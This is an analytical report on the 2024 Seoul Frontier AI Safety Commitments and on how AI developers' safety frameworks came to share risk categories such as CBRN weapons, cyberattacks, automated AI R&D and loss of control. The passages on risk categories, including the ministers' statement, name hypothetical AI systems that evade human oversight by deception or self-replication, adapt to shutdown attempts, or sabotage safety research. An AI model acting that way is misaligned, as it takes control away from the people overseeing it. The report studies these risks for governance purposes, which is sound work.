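# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the spread of common risk categories

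## What did AI developers promise at Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, are a voluntary pledge by companies that develop highly capable general-purpose AI models. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced it on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen companies as signatories. Four more joined in February 2025. Each company promised that, before the next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, it would publish a document on how it manages severe risks from its models. According to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the pledge built on the US Voluntary Commitments, the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, and agreements from the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

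Most of the documents that followed the pledge cover chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Many also cover AI systems that automate AI research or that people can no longer control. The pledge mentions none of these dangers, so the similarity between the documents needs another explanation. Several signatories published no such document, so the extent of the similarity also needs checking.

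### Frameworks, thresholds and risk categories

A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model poses them. Companies choose their own titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

A risk category is a named type of severe harm or dangerous capability that a framework tracks. Examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

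A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compared twelve frameworks and found that most describe thresholds as levels of dangerous capability, which the company then compares with the results of tests on its models. (METR is a research non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.)

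A threshold follows the logic of an if-then commitment, in which safeguards Y must be in place if a model has capability X. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits the idea to METR, the UK government, and the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, among others. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a stricter version in which the developer halts development or deployment until the safeguards exist.

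In an invented example, a developer lists biological weapons as a risk category. A model crosses the developer's threshold if it enables someone with ordinary undergraduate training in biology to produce a known pathogen, when the same person would have failed with textbooks and a search engine. The extra ability to cause harm that a model gives someone is called uplift. The developer can estimate it by giving two groups of volunteers the same harmless stand-in task and letting only one group use the model. If that group does so much better that the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to add filters that block such help and protect the model better against theft. It does not release the model until those safeguards work.

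A company can accept a rule like this without believing that such a model is close. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that the parties need only agree on what should be done if certain situations arise. That probably helped at Seoul, where some signatories had written about catastrophic risk for years and others had hardly mentioned it.

### The eight paragraphs

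AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, hosts the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text opens with the companies' promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. The companies then affirm existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws), sharing information, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and researching societal risks. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover managing risk, paragraph VI covers accountability inside the company, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover transparency towards outsiders.

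Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They consider what a model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable use and misuse. They also consider results from independent evaluators and governments, as appropriate. The wording doesn't specify how much a company should reveal about the training stage. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) combines paragraph I with the transparency promise in paragraph VII and gives a list of information to share that is far more specific than anything in the pledge. The list covers the physical, personnel and cybersecurity steps a company has taken, which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, with what resources, and for how many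 weeks or months.

In Paragraph II, the core of the commitments, companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor whether a model has crossed or is approaching one. The phrase omits who judges a risk intolerable, but because the companies set the thresholds, the decision falls to them, subject to some conditions on how they reach it.

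Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. A footnote defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Anthropic would consult the US government, Mistral AI the French government and Zhipu.ai the Chinese government, with no common authority above them. If those governments have different concerns, this condition should make the companies' frameworks differ by country.

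Thresholds should also align with "relevant international agreements" to which the home governments are party, but the text does not specify which ones. The Biological Weapons Convention is an obvious candidate because all the home governments have joined it. A company that took the condition seriously would therefore have a reason to include biological weapons in its framework. No comparable treaty covers automated AI R&D, so the condition might explain one or two of the shared categories but hardly the rest.

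Companies should also explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of when a model would pose intolerable risk. Here a signatory has to start naming dangers, though it has wide latitude in how to measure them. According to another footnote, a threshold can be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, as long as someone can assess whether a model has breached it. One company could write "the model can plan a cyberattack on a power grid unaided" and another "the yearly chance of a thousand deaths exceeds one in a million". Both would satisfy paragraph II, but readers couldn't tell which was stricter.

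In Paragraph III, companies commit to describing the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. In Paragraph IV, they commit to setting out in advance the process they will follow if a model meets or exceeds a threshold. They will continue to develop and deploy it only if they judge that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

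That last clause is the strongest in the pledge, and supporters highlighted it. In the UK government's press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe, and Beth Barnes, METR's founder, spoke of "red lines". The clause is weaker than it sounds because each company sets its own threshold, measures how close its model is to it, and judges whether the safeguards suffice. The opening section also allows each company's approach to "evolve" if it explains the change in a public update. A company about to cross its own threshold could therefore move it, give its reasons, and arguably still comply with the pledge.

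In paragraph V the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments, and to follow and contribute to "emerging best practice", research and international standards on AI risk. The second promise matters for the question of resemblance because it amounts to an instruction to look at what others are doing. Paragraph VI adds internal governance, with assigned roles and sufficient resources. Under paragraph VII companies publicly disclose how they carry out the first six paragraphs, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, including governments, as appropriate. Under paragraph VIII they explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by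 saying so.

The Paris deadline applies to the framework. The companies had 265 days from the announcement to the opening of the summit. Publication was the only part of the pledge that outsiders could easily check. It was far harder for them to tell whether a company had assessed a model well during training or would really shelve one.

### What the pledge leaves out

The commitments define frontier AI, home governments and thresholds, but not "severe risks". The word "severe" occurs three times: in the promise to publish a framework, in the reference to red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", and in paragraph II. None of these passages lists which risks or threats count as severe. The text never mentions weapons, whether chemical, biological or nuclear. It mentions cybersecurity only as something companies should invest in to protect their own models, not as a risk from models that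 help attackers. The word "misuse" appears once, with no purpose specified.

Tech Monitor reported at the time that the parties had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, regretted that the text did not mention alignment, control, or scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share), and found nothing on the risks of a company using its own models internally to build AI. It said that where the thresholds sit and whether the safeguards suffice are "absolutely crucial", but explained the gap by adding that such things are hard to evaluate or to write commitments about. Governments were more explicit than the companies, and the ministers' statement that closed the summit referred to biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New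 commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*.

The signatories probably did not all have the same unwritten list in mind either. The press release includes statements from nearly all of them. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, gave the "most pressing concerns" as misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. Peng Zhang of Zhipu.ai spoke of aligning AI systems with human values. Anna Makanju of OpenAI hoped for wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework", her own company's document. Brief remarks for a press release are weak evidence, but Gomez's list, given on the day Cohere joined, has no overlap with CBRN.

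### The signatories and the force of the pledge

Nine of the original sixteen companies have their headquarters in the United States. On 7 February 2025, the UK government added more organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and NVIDIA.

| Country | Signatories, 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 |
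|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Republic of Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The list includes very different businesses. NVIDIA mainly designs chips, Samsung mainly makes devices and components, and Magic was a small Californian company working to automate coding and research. The four late signatories joined three days before the Paris summit opened, and the update note on the official page includes no separate deadline for them.

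The pledge was voluntary, so nobody could enforce it. The text provides for no inspector, no penalty and no procedure for removing a company that fails to deliver. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, said it was too early to consider legislation to enforce AI safety, according to *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024), and argued that the voluntary agreements from Bletchley had been working. Others saw the pledge as a step towards law. Bengio said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called it a foundation for domestic regulation.

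The definition of frontier AI also gave companies leeway. The pledge covers only highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this excludes all models from developers behind the leaders. On that reading, several of the smaller signatories had promised to publish a framework for models they did not have. A company could cite this as its reason for publishing nothing. Those well behind the frontier that published anyway presumably had some motive other than meeting the pledge's strict terms.

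Concern for their reputation was the remaining pressure on companies to keep their commitments. After the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public index of the frameworks, still listed six signatories without one, and all six stayed on the list of signatories. The Effective Altruism Forum commentary complained that people paid almost no attention to what existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them, and that a company could publish "a basically meaningless" one unnoticed. If that is right, outside pressure could get a framework published but have little effect on the dangers listed in it.

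### Why frameworks might come to look alike

The Seoul pledge had no enforcement and no list of dangers, so the companies' documents might well have had little in common. But organisations in the same field often become similar. *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of this similarity. It described three processes. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since organisations that do not know what works tend to copy others that seem to know. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share training and networks and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. Mimetic and normative pressure seem likely to affect work on severe AI risk, a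 field with little agreed measurement and few experts.

Political scientists have studied the same question about governments since the 1960s, in research on policy diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, say diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's own. Their null hypothesis is that each government responds independently to its own circumstances and the results happen to match. The equivalent here is that companies building similar models each identified the same dangers on their own. Counting shared categories cannot refute this hypothesis or distinguish one kind of diffusion from another. Shipan and Volden (2008) focus on the second problem in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, a study of antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities. Learning, copying, competition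 and coercion all typically make a city more likely to adopt what its neighbours have adopted, so telling them apart requires working out what other evidence each would leave.

Peer pressure means adopting a practice because others have and because standing apart would hurt one's reputation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, predicted something similar in the Seoul press release, where he said he expected the pledge to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. If peer pressure was at work, publications should cluster just before the Paris summit, and stragglers should follow once critics named them. The pressure should be weaker where the audience cares less, for instance among companies whose customers and home press ignored the pledge. It gives little basis for predicting what the documents contain, because a thin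 document relieves the embarrassment about as well as a thorough one. Simmons and colleagues treat economic competition as a separate mechanism, in which governments match their rivals for fear of losing investment. The closest equivalent among AI developers would be competition for corporate customers who prefer suppliers with a framework. The evidence would differ mainly in that companies would respond to their direct commercial rivals rather than to the whole field.

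Emulation means copying a practice because respected actors use it, without weighing whether it works. In Shipan and Volden's example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone burnt has learned from the action, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating the actor. In their data, smaller cities copied their larger neighbours more and learned from others less, and the effect of imitation faded sooner than the other effects. Among AI developers, emulation would mean that late and small companies repeated the categories, and perhaps the wording, of early and prestigious ones, with little argument for why those risks apply to their own models. They would also make promises they lacked the means to keep. Simmons and colleagues cite research on labour treaties that many countries ratified, though only the developed ones then raised their welfare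 spending. Similarly, an AI company might set a threshold for biological uplift but have nobody on its staff able to test for it. The same suspicion about most signatories appears in the Effective Altruism Forum commentary. Braun and Gilardi (2006) distinguish peer pressure from emulation in more detail than most, listing common norms, taken-for-grantedness and symbolic imitation as separate mechanisms. Peer pressure is closest to common norms, and emulation to the other two.

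Learning means adopting or changing a practice because of evidence about the risk or about what works. If companies were learning, they would add categories to their frameworks after relevant test results or incidents, and cite that evidence in the documents. They would also remove categories or loosen thresholds when test results were reassuring, which would be the more telling sign. Simmons and colleagues describe a study of governments that cut their public sectors. These governments accepted evidence for the cuts and discounted evidence against them. Companies that only ever add categories might be doing the same. Cities could observe whether smoking bans hurt restaurants, but no developer can point to a catastrophe that a rival's framework prevented, so companies have to learn mostly from evidence about what models can do, rather than evidence that frameworks work. Garrett, Dobbin and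 Simmons, reviewing their case studies, concluded that rational learning requires more information than governments can realistically handle, and found stronger support for competition and emulation.

Legal compulsion is the easiest explanation to test, since laws have dates, texts and borders. Simmons and colleagues require a claim of coercion to identify who is coercing, show that they favour the policy, and show how they exert pressure. For frameworks, the evidence would be a statute or binding code that lists the categories, revisions that cluster around the date it takes effect, and wording that moves closer to the legal text. Companies outside the law's reach should change their frameworks less. Compulsion cannot explain the categories in a framework published before any such duty existed, although the company might have chosen them in anticipation of a law, which would leave weaker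 evidence.

The last possibility is that companies didn't copy one another but got their categories from a common source, which might be the same outside experts, government bodies or earlier research. This is close to DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure. The categories would then appear in the source's publications before they appeared in any company's framework, and companies would thank the same advisers and cite the same papers. METR is one candidate, since its index page offers help to developers and links to example frameworks it has drafted. Distinguishing a common source from emulation takes close reading. If a late framework matches Anthropic's or OpenAI's in details that no outside body had published, the company probably copied a competitor. An outside draft is the likelier origin if the framework shares details with it that neither of those companies uses. Where all three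 agree, as they may on something as broad as "biological weapons", the evidence has to come from dates, citations and people rather than wording.

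## If the pledge names no risk categories, where did the shared ones come from?

Most of the shared categories are older than the pledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks now focus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the White House, the G7 governments and three AI developers each published a list of dangers from advanced models. All five lists included biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. After the Seoul summit, several organisations presented versions of these lists to the companies that still had to write a framework. Nearly all of these efforts are documented, but there is much less evidence of what any one company took from them.

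### The lists that existed before Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to red-team their models with particular attention to several risks: biological, chemical and radiological threats, the use of models in cyberattacks, models' ability to copy themselves or control physical systems, and social harms such as discrimination. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct followed in October, with a similar list that added nuclear weapons and models that train other models. Neither text set thresholds, so a company could honour both without deciding how much help with a pathogen would be too much.

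Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), in force from 19 September 2023, attached consequences to the dangers and named two sources of catastrophic risk. These were misuse, such as CBRN and cyber threats, and "autonomy and replication", meaning AI systems that spread and act against the wishes of their builders or users, even if nobody intends harm. The policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. This definition largely determined which risks the policy covered. Misinformation, bias and toxicity did not meet it, and Anthropic left them to its other safety work.

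Anthropic's policy took its structure from the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its existing models at AI Safety Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe above what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it completed half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication. Anthropic promised tighter security before training such a model and stronger safeguards before deploying it. It started with tests for biological weapons and planned to work with cyber experts "in the near future". It acknowledged continuing disagreement about how these harms would come about.

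Anthropic acknowledged that it had written the policy in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and of government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. It thanked ARC Evals, now called METR, for "substantial advice and collaboration". ARC Evals specialised in testing for autonomous replication and advised on Anthropic's tests for it. Replication probably appears in the first framework partly because a small group of outside evaluators had already worked out how to measure it.

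In autumn 2023, the UK government tried a smaller version of what it later did at Seoul. According to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), it encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit opened on 1 November, partly so that they would share safety practices. In an update for that summit, OpenAI (2023) announced a new team, Preparedness, to track risks in cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, kept the first three categories, renamed the fourth "model autonomy", and expanded it to include automated AI R&D.

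OpenAI explained its choice more fully than Anthropic had. It had looked for the minimal set of "tripwires" required for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It grouped the risks partly for convenience. With separate categories, it could adapt a model to each danger and test for the worst case, use specialists from each field, and apply safeguards to one danger without restricting everything else. OpenAI called its risk levels speculative and said the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

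Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024 shortly before the Seoul summit, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D. In passages that METR later reproduced, the company said it had identified the main ways a model could cause harm in each field, then set thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. This is close to OpenAI's reasoning about tripwires. The framework gave automated AI R&D a separate heading, with two thresholds. A model would cross the first if it could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the second if it could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

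Anthropic and OpenAI seem unlikely to have identified the same dangers independently. Both referred in their frameworks to the White House commitments they had made in July 2023. OpenAI also credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, linked to ARC Evals' post on the idea, and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Both companies measured biological uplift against what a person could do with textbooks and a search engine. Two teams could easily choose that baseline separately, so it is weak evidence alone. Together with the acknowledgements, it suggests that the frameworks came from a small group of people who read one another's work and dealt with the same governments. The evidence that Google DeepMind shared these influences is weaker and rests mainly on dates and its framework's resemblance to the other two.

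By then, government testers were using much the same categories. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested publicly available models in April 2024. It reported in *Our fourth progress report* (2024) that the tests covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, autonomous systems and safeguards.

The early frameworks differed more than their headings did. Google DeepMind described autonomy and machine learning R&D as misuse risks, in which people use a capable model to cause harm or let it reach others who would. Anthropic also worried about a model causing harm when nobody wants it to. OpenAI covered both, since an autonomous model could help people carry out misuse on a large scale, and a model that had copied itself elsewhere might adapt to attempts to shut it down. Counting "autonomy" as a shared category in May 2024 would therefore have combined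 loss of control with a kind of misuse.

### The ministers' statement

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' pledge, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The statement, printed in full in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives two examples of severe risk, where the companies' text gives none. The first is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without explicit human permission. The ministers were concerned with a model's propensity to evade oversight as well as its ability. They did not name cyberattacks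 or automated AI R&D.

They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. Within a day of the pledge, companies therefore had a good indication of what its phrase "relevant international agreements" meant.

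The United States, Canada, France, the Republic of Korea and the United Arab Emirates all signed the statement, and every company outside China that signed the commitments was based in one of these countries. Chinese representatives took part in the discussions, but the UK government did not list China among the countries that signed. Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company in the original sixteen, therefore had no such cue from its own government.

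All three early frameworks came before the statement, so the categories cannot have originated there. The statement could still have given later companies a reason to keep biological weapons and loss of control as categories. They needed another source for cyberattacks, and one possible source was the Hiroshima code, which covers them. In the separate Seoul Declaration of 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the EU backed that code and noted the companies' pledge in the same paragraph.

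The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe and define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. A company that waited for governments to settle the list would therefore have had little time left to write its own framework.

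### From the summit to the deadline

A hypothetical signatory some way behind the leading developers has no framework in May 2024 and no staff who specialise in weapons or cyberattacks. The Seoul text contains a deadline and an outline for it to follow, but no list of dangers.

The first practical help came on 29 August 2024, when METR published the original version of its comparison, covering the three frameworks that then existed. METR offered their shared elements as a way to fill out the pledge's broad aims. It listed four dangerous capabilities (help with biological weapons, cyberoffence, autonomous replication and automated AI R&D) and printed long extracts from the companies' documents under each one. The invented developer could take its categories from the list and the wording for its thresholds from the extracts.

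METR's summary presented the four capabilities as common ground, but the three companies agreed less than it implied. For cyberoffence and automated AI R&D, METR quoted only Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic had only announced plans for cyber evaluations, and automated AI R&D was not one of its two sources of catastrophic risk. METR also counted evaluations described in model cards, the technical summaries that companies publish alongside a model, which may partly explain why the summary showed more agreement than the extracts. METR left out persuasion, which only OpenAI tracked as a category.

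Developers could easily have copied from the comparison, but there is no public record of who did. It had readers in the industry, since the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cited it in November 2024 as a source of examples. METR issued a new edition that month.

The Frontier Model Forum published its own guidance, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, on 8 November. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* (2024), every member had signed the Seoul Commitments. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and three of the six had yet to publish a framework. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* presented a "preliminary consensus among member firms" that frameworks should identify and analyse risks from CBRN weapons development and cyberattacks. Other categories might emerge, such as risks from increasingly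 autonomous systems, but there was no broad consensus on them.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is the best-documented route by which Amazon, Meta and Microsoft came to the shared categories. Three months before the deadline, the Forum, an industry association to which all three belong, said that a framework should cover CBRN and cyberattacks. Its members could not agree on autonomy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already tracked some form of it, so the hesitation probably came from the other three, or from doubts about how to define the category. The guidance was not binding, and the Forum acknowledged that other approaches might also meet the commitments.

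### The San Francisco conference

Two weeks later, on 21 and 22 November, the UK AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) held a conference on safety frameworks in the San Francisco Bay Area, directly after the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting there. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024) had announced the conference on 19 September as a chance for companies to share ideas while they developed their frameworks.

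Attendance was by invitation only. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, describes the main audience as staff at signatory companies who were working on the commitments, followed by researchers in related fields. The department's later reply, *Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), lists more than forty other organisations, including METR, the Frontier Model Forum, the Carnegie Endowment, the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, the EU AI Office, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Nearly everyone who had written guidance on frameworks that year was therefore invited to the same event.

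The AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) includes the call for submissions that the organisers sent to invitees. The call had twelve topics. Under one, signatories could present a current or draft framework, or part of one, and ask for feedback. Another was what support would help companies without a framework or a frontier model. Others included how companies should assess risks, who should set thresholds and how large the different risks currently were. None of the topics was which risks a framework should cover. Perhaps the organisers thought each company should decide that for itself, or perhaps they considered the list more or less settled.

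According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), 100 people from signatory companies, universities and civil society took part, with presentations on 51 accepted papers. GovAI wrote that the discussions produced "several areas of consensus" but did not say what they were.

The conference proceedings might have answered the question, but they do not seem to have been published. The AI Security Institute had said it intended to publish a lightly edited set, with most of the submissions, closer to the event, but its conference page still had no link to them in June 2026. Without them, public documents do not show whether participants discussed a common list of categories, which companies brought drafts, or whether any company added a category as a result. Staff from signatories probably exchanged ideas, since that was the purpose of the event, but any effect on their choice of categories is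 an inference.

Some companies had more direct help. GovAI reported giving several companies, which it did not name, feedback on their frameworks. METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, assisted the Emirati company G42. Such advice could spread categories between frameworks more reliably than a conference talk, because an adviser can point out a section missing from a draft.

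People moved between these organisations too. GovAI listed Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the EU AI Office among the places where its fellows from 2024 went on to work. DiMaggio and Powell expected moves like these to make organisations more alike. But no one has shown that a former fellow added a particular risk to a company's framework.

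### A template with the dangers filled in

The hypothetical developer's easiest option was to fill in a template. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for companies whose models are not yet at the forefront, with blanks for committee names, test scores and thresholds. It lists three hazardous capabilities: help with chemical or biological weapons, advanced cyberoffence and automated AI R&D. A bracketed note allows a company to add more. A company that keeps the list as it is therefore takes its categories from METR but has to work out its own thresholds.

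METR designed the draft to require little work at first. The invented developer starts by running its model on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), some of which measure general ability and others skills related to the three dangers. For one of the biological tests, on laboratory protocols, METR gave reference scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The draft leaves the threshold blank, and the developer might fill in 45%. If its models score below every threshold it has chosen, and it has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data, it has to do little more than repeat the tests. If any of these conditions fails, the more demanding second half of the policy takes effect.

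In that half, the company tests for the dangerous capabilities themselves. For chemical and biological weapons, METR suggested an uplift test on people without technical expertise. A model that crosses the threshold would need filters and refusals strong enough to prevent meaningful uplift, and security that could stop most criminal groups from stealing it. The requirements for automated AI R&D are stricter. The company would have to protect the model against national intelligence services and argue in writing that it would not cause unacceptable outcomes, such as sabotaging safety research, before using it even internally. For cyberoffence, METR proposed a looser study of whether the model could do catastrophic damage out of proportion to its benefits for defence.

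The draft fits the Seoul pledge closely. METR left spaces for the company to explain how it chose its thresholds and to give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, both of which paragraph II requires. A footnote refers readers to the Hiroshima process's list of dangers for comparison with the draft's own. A company that thought its models might be too weak for the pledge to cover it could use the draft to publish a framework without immediately paying for expensive tests.

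The document's date makes it harder to know how much it influenced companies before the deadline. The surviving version cites a Carnegie paper from December 2024, so companies could have used that version for at most about ten weeks before the Paris summit. METR may have shared earlier drafts, but there is no public evidence that it did. The document calls its example drafts "illustrative only" and says they are not recommendations. A later example from METR follows EU rules instead.

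By February 2025, the invented developer could have had a framework on the standard dangers without doing any research of its own. It might have taken the four capabilities from METR's comparison in August, checked them against the Forum's guidance in November, shown a draft to other signatories in San Francisco and borrowed the testing scheme from the template over the winter. All of these opportunities existed, and there is good evidence that the organisers aimed the conference at companies in this position. But this sequence is a reconstruction of what a real company might have done. A team could equally have started from OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework in June 2024.

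### How to tell the routes apart

The lists that signatories could have used do not match, and the differences may help to show where a later framework came from.

| Source | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Replication or loss of control | Automated AI R&D | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Yes, within CBRN | Yes | Yes | Not one of its two main risks | No |
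| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes, within CBRN | Yes | Yes, within autonomy | Yes, within autonomy | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biological only | Yes | Yes, as misuse | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only as a way to evade oversight |
| METR comparison, August 2024 | Biological only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, November 2024 | Yes, within CBRN | Yes | No consensus | No | No |
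| METR template, December 2024 or later | Yes | Yes | Not listed by default | Yes | No |

Biological weapons don't help identify a framework's source because they appear in every row. Cyberattacks help little, since only the ministers left them out. A framework limited to CBRN and cyberattacks would fit the Forum's guidance, but a cautious company might also choose those two on its own. METR's template is the more likely source if a company lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI R&D, omits replication, and uses public benchmarks to decide when serious testing begins.

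Automated AI R&D gives the best evidence of where the shared categories came from. The ministers did not name it in May 2024, and the Forum did not include it that November. Among the government texts, the Hiroshima code comes closest because it refers to models that train other models, but that is quite different from a threshold for AI systems that take over a laboratory's research. A company far behind the frontier also had little reason to expect its own models to take over that research soon. If such a company set a threshold for automated AI R&D by February 2025, it most likely got the idea from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or METR.

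## Did the deadline and peer pressure make companies publish?

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework, and seven of those first did so between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The other eight signatories had not published a framework on severe risks by September 2026. The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish but not others, so an explanation based on peer pressure has to account for both groups.

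### The publication record

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has the fullest set of dates. Zhu collected every public version of the companies' frameworks, starting with the companies' own pages.

| Period | Signatory | Headquarters | First framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | Anthropic | United States | 19 September 2023 |
| | OpenAI | United States | 18 December 2023 |
| | Google | United States | 17 May 2024 |
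| Between Seoul and January 2025 | Naver | Republic of Korea | 17 June 2024 |
| | Magic (signed February 2025) | United States | 2 July 2024 |
| Fortnight up to the summit's opening | Meta | United States | 3 February 2025 |
| | G42 | United Arab Emirates | 6 February 2025 |
| | Microsoft | United States | 8 February 2025 |
| | Amazon | United States | 9 February 2025 |
| | xAI | United States | 10 February 2025 (draft) |
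| After the opening | Cohere | Canada | 11 February 2025 |
| | NVIDIA (signed February 2025) | United States | 17 February 2025 |
| None by September 2026 | IBM, Inflection AI | United States | |
| | Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI | China | |
| | Samsung Electronics | Republic of Korea | |
| | Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | |
| | Mistral AI | France | |

Where other records exist, they match these dates. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) also gives 3 February for Meta, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is marked version 1, February 2025. Amazon's filename ends in "2 7 final 2 9", which looks like a final draft from Friday 7 February that someone changed on Sunday 9 February. Cohere's framework seems to have come out on the second day of the summit. That was late if the deadline was the start of the summit, but *Towards Frontier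 Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gave the deadline only as the summit of 10 and 11 February.

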